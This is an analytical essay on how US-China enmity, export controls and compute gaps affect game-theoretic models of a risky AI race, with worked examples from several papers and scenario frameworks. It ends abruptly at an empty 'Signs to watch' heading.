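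In May 2026 Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), predicted that a "tactical truce" would probably keep relations fairly stable for the rest of the year. With under four weeks left in the year, the truce has held through three summits, although BIS issued its widest new control of Trump's second term in November. The forecast did not specify a measure of stability, so whether this still counts as "relative stability" depends on whether one looks at tariffs or chips.

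## How hostility changes the outcome of a modelled race

Assumptions about how hostile the United States and China are can change the outcome of a modelled AI race in two ways. First, a team that dreads its rival's victory may cut back on safety to finish first. Second, China's computing power depends partly on what the United States lets it buy or rent. These effects can work against each other, because a control that slows China may also make it more afraid of losing.

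### Enmity and corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of risk-taking that several later models build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

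A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities run from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which often decides the race when μ is 1 but rarely does when μ is 20.

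Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. This could happen, since a laboratory can know exactly how many chips it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium (where no team can gain by changing its choice alone) they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It overtakes the best of its rivals if its own capability fell in the narrow band just below what it needed to win. That band has width ε, so the chance is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra victory gains it the difference, se. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. In equilibrium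 the gain and the cost are equal:

ε × se/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety can't exceed 1, so the full solution is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. This matches the formula in the paper. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their three formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

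| Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know no one's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

These figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates of the danger in a real race. Nobody has measured e or μ for the United States and China.

A forecaster who is unsure how hostile the relationship is shouldn't simply assume a middle value. Suppose the teams in the model know no one's capability, and e is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The risk is 0 in the first case and 37.5% in the second, so the mean risk is 18.75%. Putting the average e of 0.5 into the formula gives a risk of 0, because the risk stays at 0 until e passes 0.5 and then climbs steeply. When both possible values are above 0.5, the error is smaller, and using the average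 overstates the risk. If e is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the mean risk is 33.3%, while the average e of 0.8 gives 37.5%.

This version of the model multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so the two matter equally. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 0.5. A scenario with half a dozen American laboratories and several Chinese ones can therefore be dangerous even if the two governments get on fairly well. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry into more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

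Enmity in this sense differs from hostile language. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why enmity (e) might be high. The states may already be rivals, as the United States and Germany were when the United States was developing the atomic bomb. It would presumably have taken fewer risks if its competitor had been Britain. Or the technology may promise so much power that losing would be terrible. Few governments would cut corners on a new fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy. Summits and warmer public opinion can reduce the rivalry, but not the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. A forecaster could therefore be right that relations have improved since 2023 and still need a high value of e.

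### Rhodium's two paths for the compute gap

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the compute gap. It counted all computing power installed in the United States as American.

Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power but channels the business through the largest US cloud companies. The gap between the US and China peaks at 7x in 2027 and then shrinks. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress keep restricting remote access (the subject of the November 2026 rule), stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. In that case, the gap reaches 12x in 2027. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many AI chips China can make itself.

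| Compute gap in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

China's computing power in these scenarios comes mainly from chips made at home, licensed imports, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. US policy directly affects the last three. Rhodium Group thinks Washington has to close the smuggling routes and regulate remote access under either policy, because otherwise Chinese firms don't need the licensed channels.

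If American computing power is set at 100 in each year, Chinese firms have about 14 in 2027 under the transactional policy and 8 under strict enforcement, or roughly 40% less. In 2030, under the transactional policy, they have 33 if Chinese production grows fast and 20 if it doesn't. Under strict enforcement, they have 20 and 6. Fast production growth therefore adds about 13 or 14 units under either policy, and the looser policy adds about as much at either rate of growth. These figures are rough because they are calculated from rounded published ratios, but by 2030 Chinese production seems to matter about as much as American policy.

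Strict enforcement may also make fast Chinese production more likely. Sheehan warned in 2022 that bans would push Chinese designers and factories to work together, and Jensen Huang makes a similar argument against tighter controls today. If they are right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict enforcement with fast production and a transactional policy with slow production, and the table gives 5x for both. In that extreme case, the choice of policy would not affect the gap in 2030, though it would still have a large effect in 2027. How much the controls matter to a scenario therefore depends a good deal on when its decisive period falls.

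China's progress so far is a reason for caution about the fast path. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This figure compares single chips, so it matches Rhodium's 17x only by coincidence. Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them, but only if Chinese factories can produce enough.

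### From computing power to capability

A compute gap affects the outcome of a race only as far as it produces better AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects it to, arguing that the country with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and use its AI more widely, and that each of these helps with the next round of development. If export controls increasingly hold China back, CNAS expects the capability gap to widen.

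So far, a lead in computing power seems only loosely connected to a lead in AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models. Chinese laboratories have learned a lot from American ones, by legitimate means and otherwise, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a leading and a following country, assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed. A country with 12 times as much computing power would then do research about 3.5 times as fast, and one with 3 times as much about 1.7 times as fast. The difference between Rhodium's policies is therefore still significant, but much smaller in research speed than in computing power.

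### When a lead makes room for caution

Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives a simple rule for weighing the two effects against each other. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ, measured on the same scale as safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. A victory at that level is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

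s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can safely choose a level of caution s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. For a given lead, more enmity therefore allows less caution. If a policy increases both the lead and enmity, the leader can be more careful only if the lead grows by a larger proportion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a transactional policy gives the United States a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. The US safety level is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Strict enforcement increases the lead by half, to 0.45. The risk falls to 25% if enmity rises only to 0.6, but grows to 50% if enmity rises to 0.9. The two policies are equally dangerous if enmity rises to 0.75, because it has also grown by half.

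Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the condition above depends only on the runner-up's. With the United States ahead, the relevant enmity is how badly China's leaders would take an American victory. Export controls seem most likely to do harm by increasing that enmity, because a government that has lost access to chips has good reason to expect the winner to withhold the benefits of superintelligence too. American fears of China would matter more if China were ahead, or if neither side knew who was.

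The rule assumes that both sides can see the size of the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when neither side can. They also drop the assumption that the highest score always wins, so a better score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. If the race is not very decisive, luck has a large influence on the result, so cutting safety gains little and even bitter rivals are careful. If it is highly decisive, the smallest advantage determines the winner, and teams are strongly tempted to cut corners.

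They also find that whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones.

Their historical cases include an example of each danger. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The space race shows what can happen when a close contest becomes public. The Eisenhower administration had been content to run its satellite programme slowly, but treated it with more urgency after Sputnik.

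The missile case suggests that a 12x compute gap might not make Washington relax. A lead doesn't calm a government that doesn't believe it is ahead, and American officials could easily suspect a secret Chinese project or a large stock of smuggled chips. Secrecy also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms choosing how fast to develop a dangerous technology. According to the summary of its results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

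AI that improves itself could make the race more decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, a highly decisive race can become extremely dangerous even at low levels of enmity. The people who most want to widen the lead want to because they expect a decisive moment, so they also have the most reason to worry about raising enmity.

### When the laggard gambles

A wide lead can also make the country behind more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits to use the technology safely unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it is willing to take the risk, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. China's laboratories,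 which most estimates put two to eight months behind, look more like the capable laggard than the weak one. In this model, controls that kept China slightly behind while making it more hostile would be the worst combination.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result with a simpler choice. Two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The model expresses the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. It also includes a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1, which covers hostility and works much like enmity. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their formulas don't always favour a pause.

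The table uses those formulas and one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty. A "clear leader" is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Winner's advantage | Position | Cost of losing control at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which the leader pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Level | 0.8 | 5.9 |
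| 0.7 | Clear leader | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Clear leader | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A wide gap between the leader and the laggard makes the leader much more willing to pause by itself, but makes a mutual pause harder to keep. The laggard would probably lose anyway, so it risks little by racing, and a paused leader gives it a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

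Suppose the winner's advantage is 1 and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the states are level, there are two stable outcomes. Either they trust each other and both pause, with no risk of disaster, or they don't and both race, with a 15% risk. If one state has a wide lead, it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 38% of the time, so the risk of disaster is 5.7%. A wide lead is therefore safer than parity if the chance that level states would trust each other is below 62%, and more dangerous if it is above that.

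This gives the disagreement over American policy a fairly precise meaning. Someone who believes that relations with China have broken down permanently should put the chance of trust well below 62% and prefer a wide lead. Someone who sees the three summits of 2026 as a sign that agreement is possible may prefer to avoid a wide lead. The 62% figure depends on the model's inputs, and both states in the model choose only once, whereas real governments could build trust in stages.

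Katzke and Futerman (2024) think cooperation is more achievable than people assume. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race regardless. They start from two beliefs that people use to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race risks provoking a great-power war as well as a loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

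*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when each side moves, because a country would suffer the disaster whoever caused it and holding back offers no protection. Greater fear of AI would therefore not slow the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that pauses and wins avoids the disaster, so greater fear favours a pause. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one country's caution makes everyone safer. That is plausible if the careful country is likely to finish first, but much less so if a careless rival is about to overtake it.

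### What the leader does with the extra time

A lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it for safety. Gan's model separates the value of the lead from the value of the pause the lead allows. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, or learning from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

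In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader pauses for those 12 months to do safety research and then resumes. Both figures use assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which an unrestrained race to very advanced AI is extremely dangerous, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

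| Change to the follower | Months it needs to catch a halted leader | Risk after the leader's longest safe pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion from the leader halved | 14.9 | 18% |

The middle two rows represent hardware restrictions, such as chip controls, and the last represents better protection of the leader's methods. In this model, hardware restrictions reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points, while a pause by the leader reduces it by 51, about ten times as much. Better security also reduces the risk more than hardware restrictions do, but Gan doesn't model what any of these measures would cost or how the follower would react to them.

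A hostile leader might not stop, because a government that has tightened controls out of fear of its rival may be especially reluctant to give that rival time to catch up. Momentum may also keep the leader going. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries which give up safety rules for a technological lead are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits", because leads in AI don't last. Forecasters who give the United States a large compute lead should therefore state separately whether the country uses it to slow down. Supporters of strict controls, such as Anthropic, say the country should slow down.

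Gan's results are even more sensitive to what happens after the leader finishes. The 29% figure assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI in the model also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by defensive action. If the follower carries on and its AI remains dangerous, the risk after the same pause is 94%. A longer lead then helps very little unless the follower also becomes more careful, and relations between the two countries matter more than the size of the lead.

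A mutual pause does better than a unilateral one, mainly because it can last longer. After 24 months the risk falls to 7% if the first arrival ends the danger, but is still 79% if it doesn't. But computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so with each month a secret restart would succeed faster and each side would need to monitor the other more closely. In Gan's main example, the pause is worth the monitoring to both governments until about month 19.

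The compute gap affects such an agreement in two ways. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement to begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Keeping China short of chips therefore helps, but the follower also has to gain something from the agreement. If it expects to get 45% of the control over the outcome of a renewed race, instead of half, cheating becomes more tempting and the pause is sustainable only until about month 11. At 40%, the pause lasts about three months.

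*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds a similar limit in a different kind of bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within a middle range. Controls could move the United States and China into or out of that range, and nobody has yet worked out which of Rhodium's ratios, from 3x to 17x, fall within it.

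## Three ways to handle the relationship in a scenario

AI scenarios and their critics have treated the relationship between Washington and Beijing in three ways. Some scenarios assume that the two countries will remain rivals and compare the results of different American policies. Others treat the relationship as unknown and describe a separate future for each way it might go. A few critics of race scenarios object that forecasts affect the relationship, so predicting a race helps to cause one. Each approach is useful but tends to produce a different kind of mistake.

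### Holding the rivalry fixed

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. The scenarios differ only in American policy. In both, the Chinese Communist Party wants to lead in AI and would use it for repression and military power.

In the first scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts Chinese companies off from foreign data centres, tightens its limits on chipmaking tools and acts against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories release in 2028. In the second scenario, Washington leaves these gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres around the world with older Chinese chips, which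 they can spare because customers in China use American ones.

A government can choose its own policy but not its rival's intentions, so it makes sense to vary the policy and hold the intentions constant. Any difference between the two endings then comes from policy. The method also suits anyone who thinks the hostility is deep, because if Beijing would pursue the most advanced AI whatever Washington did, a scenario in which it relaxes has little use. The comparison also leads to claims that others can check. For example, Anthropic cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another in which tighter restrictions give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China.

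With this method, it is easy to make the mistake of treating the rival as if it didn't react. Chinese chipmaking stays weak in both of Anthropic's scenarios. Anthropic considers the worry that controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking and finds little evidence for it, which may be right. But strict controls followed by fast Chinese growth should have a separate scenario, because Rhodium Group estimates that this combination would leave the same 5x gap in 2030 as a looser policy with slow growth.

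Tighter controls also do not make China's leaders more afraid of losing. Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. That is plausible if Beijing accepts that it has lost, but a government that expects the winner to dominate it might gamble instead, as the side that is behind does in some models of hostile races.

Anthropic avoids calling the competition a race because the word suggests a finish line. But it also argues that the United States may be able to "lock in" its lead if it acts soon, because AI is increasingly used to build its own successors, which turns a lead in compute into a lead in methods. If so, the competition has something close to a finish line, and a scenario can't easily leave out how China would react to the prospect of losing.

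Events since May have also combined parts of both scenarios. BIS restricted remote access in November, as in the first, but only after Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter, as in the second. A writer who assumes one consistent US policy until 2028 will miss this kind of mixture.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers who sell cheaper models, and it wants Washington to restrict their chips, make it clearly illegal to distil American models without permission, and promote American AI abroad. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it loses a sale whenever Washington refuses a licence. Transformer reports that Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Phenomenal World (2025) described the consensus behind the controls as breaking down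 in October 2025, partly because American technology companies were looking abroad for growth. A commercial interest doesn't make either company wrong, but each would probably have taken the same position whatever the evidence, so a forecaster should infer very little from their positions and give more attention to the data they cite.

### Making the relationship a variable

Jake Sullivan announced in 2022 that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible. He has since recommended planning for several futures at once. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask three questions with two possible answers each. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and eventually limited? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs? And is China racing to the frontier, or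 putting its resources elsewhere and planning to imitate? The answers combine into eight worlds, and the full essay (reprinted by Kritik Bakış, 2026) covers each one.

| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | One: between an arms race and a space race | Two: the US stands alone at the top |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Three: it spreads to everyone | Four: a brief American lead |
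| **Bounded AI, hard to copy** | Five: a long innovation race | Six: a comfortable American lead |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy** | Seven: a race to spread products | Eight: much like earlier technologies |

The best policy differs considerably between these worlds. In World One, Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and might consider a new Manhattan Project. In World Seven, controls are less useful and might make it harder to sell American systems abroad. In World Two, the United States could slow down for safety alone, without waiting for other countries, because no rival would be close behind.

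Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They also advise officials to hedge against the worst worlds, even unlikely ones, and to prefer policies they can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of movement on each question and revise the odds.

This approach is valuable because it exposes assumptions. Two people arguing about chip controls may agree about what controls can do but disagree about which world they are in. Anthropic's recommendations fit the worlds in which China races and finds it hard to catch up once Washington closes the gaps in its controls. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack". That aim makes more sense if breakthroughs are easy to copy and customers matter more than a temporary lead.

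The three questions are not independent, because Beijing has much more reason to race if superintelligence is close and hard to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence is close, a 50% chance that it is hard to copy and a 30% chance that China races. Multiplying these gives World One a probability of 7.5%. But if the chance that China races is 60% when superintelligence is close and hard to copy, and 20% otherwise, it is still 30% overall, and World One has a probability of 15%. Treating the questions as independent therefore halves the estimated probability of the world in which mistakes would do the most harm.

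Sullivan and Feldman are aware of the connection. They write that American policy can make copying harder or easier, and that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". World Two could therefore become World One within days, but a grid cannot show movement between its cells.

The technology can also cool the rivalry. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, bases its scenarios on how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it, and leaves US-China tension in the background. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI stalls in 2026, officials conclude that it won't give anyone a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades even though the trade war continues. AI didn't stall in 2026, but the scenario illustrates that hostility over trade and over AI can change independently.

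The eight worlds also leave out uncertainty about US policy. Sullivan, who advised a president, treats export controls as a choice the government makes after studying the situation, but a forecaster has to predict that choice. The administration banned the H20 and then licensed it within three months, so any scenario needs a probability for what Washington will do as well as for what China wants. Adding this as a fourth question would give sixteen worlds, too many to describe properly. It may be simpler to let American policy change the odds that China finds it hard to catch up.

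Sullivan and Feldman also don't give probabilities, so whatever happens by 2030 will resemble one of their worlds and nobody will be able to say they were wrong. The same was true of the scenarios behind Foretell. That matters little for preparing officials for surprises, but a forecaster has to assign probabilities.

### When predicting a race helps to cause one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. They thought either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They also accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

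Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since gone further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The headline of his magazine article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, adds that American companies are. He disputes what Americans believe about China's intentions, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will reach a point after which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

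The argument describes a loop. An American company or official announces that China is racing. Washington responds with money for AI, weaker safety rules or tighter controls. Chinese leaders take this as proof that the United States wants to dominate them, and start a programme they otherwise would not have. Americans then cite the programme as evidence that they were right.

Transformer gives good evidence for the start of the loop. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for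 advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in support of looser copyright rules.

There is much less evidence that such talk changes Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published its plan, which opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. A single remark proves little, but it suggests that the loop could work by weakening the people in Beijing who argue for restraint.

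A US programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI would be a stronger test. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in 2024. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz repeats a journalist's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI. He argues that following the recommendation might start the race it was meant to respond to. Congress has not set up such a programme, so nobody has seen how China would react to one.

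Whether forecasts can have this effect depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that each would then prefer to hold back too. If so, anything that makes the governments doubt each other's restraint, including a widely read forecast, can lead both to race. If each would race whatever it expected of the other, forecasts make no difference.

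Many people who favour racing believe that China would race anyway, so the United States loses nothing by starting. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* attributes the race to the technology. The first side to get AGI gains so much, and the second loses so much, that each is tempted to launch an unsafe system just to prevent the other from launching first. Ferguson also treats the race between the superpowers as a fact, limited only by money and physical resources. Foreign Affairs' "snowball effect" depends on actions, and Chinese officials know that they can't buy Nvidia's best chips, whatever American essays say.

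The appeal to incentives is incomplete because, in the Lowy Institute's account, fear that the other will get there first drives both governments, and talk can raise or lower that fear. The point about actions is harder to answer, because China's drive for self-reliance began long before anyone in Washington worried about AGI. In Transformer's view, concern about AGI partly drove Biden's chip policy, but it reports that the idea of a decisive AGI race became popular in Washington only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month after BIS issued its first broad rules. So talk of an AGI race can't have created the rivalry over technology, though it may have pushed that rivalry towards AGI.

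Those who deny that China is racing seem to be right about the present. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, but they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

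These sources are less independent than they seem. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that its reporter and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and another colleague. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper, and two of those three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Four publications that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than two. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and supported organisations that shaped Biden's controls. Its criticism of the race story covers both, which makes that criticism somewhat more credible.

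People who think forecasts cause races risk making their view impossible to test, because they can blame the forecasts if a race begins and credit the warnings if none does. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, comes close to doing this. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, it warns that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. A forecaster can avoid this problem by stating how large an effect forecasts have.

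Suppose the chance of a race is 20% if nobody predicts one, and every 10 points of published probability add 3 points to the true one. If forecasters publish 60%, the true chance rises to 38%, so their forecast makes a race more likely but is still wrong. Only a forecast of about 29% would be accurate. Now suppose forecasts have much more influence, so that the chance starts at 5% and every 10 published points add 9. A forecast of 10% then leads to a true chance of 14%, and a forecast of 90% leads to 86%. Almost any forecast would look accurate, and forecasters would in effect be choosing the outcome.

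The weak version is much easier to believe. Governments pay attention to chips, budgets and weapons, and most forecasts reach few of the people who make decisions about them. Under the weak version, a forecaster who lowers an estimate to keep the peace gives up accuracy for a small effect. Publishing conditional forecasts would be better, such as the chance that China pools its chips if Washington funds a national AGI project and the chance if it doesn't. Forecasters could then be frank about the danger of a race while also showing officials how they could avoid one.

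### How much it matters whether hostility lasts

A forecaster who treats American policy as a variable needs to know how long each phase tends to last. In this example, Washington is either in a hostile phase, when it enforces its controls strictly, or in a bargaining phase, when it trades them away. A hostile phase has a 0.8 probability of continuing into the next year, and a bargaining phase has a 0.7 probability. Both numbers are invented.

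If Washington is hostile now, the chance that it will be hostile next year is 80%. The chance for the second year is 70%, which combines the chance that it stays hostile throughout (0.8 × 0.8) and the chance that it bargains for a year and then turns hostile again (0.2 × 0.3). The same calculation gives 65% for the third year. If Washington is bargaining now, the chance of hostility is 30% next year, 45% in the second year and 52.5% in the third. Both sequences approach 60%, so after three years the starting point has lost most of its influence.

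In a lasting shift, hostility rarely ends once it begins. If it continues with probability 0.98 instead of 0.8, hostility now implies a 96% chance of hostility in three years. The table combines these figures with Rhodium's compute gaps for 2030, using its strict enforcement case for the hostile phase and its transactional policy case for the bargaining phase. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the gap is 17x in the hostile phase and 5x in the bargaining phase. If it grows fast, the gaps are 5x and 3x.

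| Phase now | Chance that hostility continues each year | Hostile in three years | Average gap, slow Chinese growth | Average gap, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.8 | 52.5% | 11.3x | 4.1x |
| Hostile | 0.8 | 65% | 12.8x | 4.3x |
| Bargaining | 0.98 | 64% | 12.7x | 4.3x |
| Hostile | 0.98 | 96% | 16.5x | 4.9x |

If US policy is hostile now and Chinese production grows slowly, a lasting shift raises the average gap from 12.8x to 16.5x, or by 29%. With fast growth, it raises the gap by only 14%. Whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly matters much more, changing the average gap by a factor of about three in every row. Forecasters of the 2030 compute gap should therefore probably spend most of their time on Chinese chip factories.

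Whether Washington is friendly this year also has little effect on the forecast. If hostility continues with probability 0.8, starting from bargaining rather than hostility lowers the average gap only from 12.8x to 11.3x. The current phase matters more if hostility is lasting, because Washington has to leave bargaining before lasting hostility can begin.

The averages are dangerous to use because no future in the example has a gap of 12.8x. With slow Chinese growth, the gap is either 17x or 5x. Suppose that American laboratories would pause for safety only if the gap were above 10x. In a scenario set at the average, they would be certain to pause, when the true chance is 65%. The average also depends on how one writes the ratio. If American compute is 100, Chinese compute is about 6 when the gap is 17x and 20 when it is 5x. The weighted average of those is 10.8, which is a gap of 9.2x instead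 of 12.8x. It is safer to write a separate scenario for each gap and give each a probability.

Even the two separate figures oversimplify. Rhodium's 17x assumes strict enforcement throughout, but if hostility has a 0.8 probability of continuing each year, the chance that it lasts all three years is only 51%. In another 14% of cases, policy ends up hostile, but only after Washington spends a year or two bargaining. China would keep any chips it bought during that time, so the gap would be below 17x.

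The record since 2022 could help to choose between 0.8 and 0.98, but people disagree about how to label 2025. Suppose that the two figures are equally likely at first and that 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all hostile. If 2025 counts as a bargaining year, because of the H20 and the Busan truce, then hostility continued twice and ended. That sequence has a probability of 12.8% under the first figure and 1.9% under the second, so the chance of a lasting shift falls from 50% to 13%. If 2025 counts as hostile, because Washington kept Blackwell chips and chipmaking tools out of the bargaining, then hostility continued three times and the chance rises to 65%. Much of the disagreement over whether the shift is lasting is therefore about which controls to count.

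### Signs to watch

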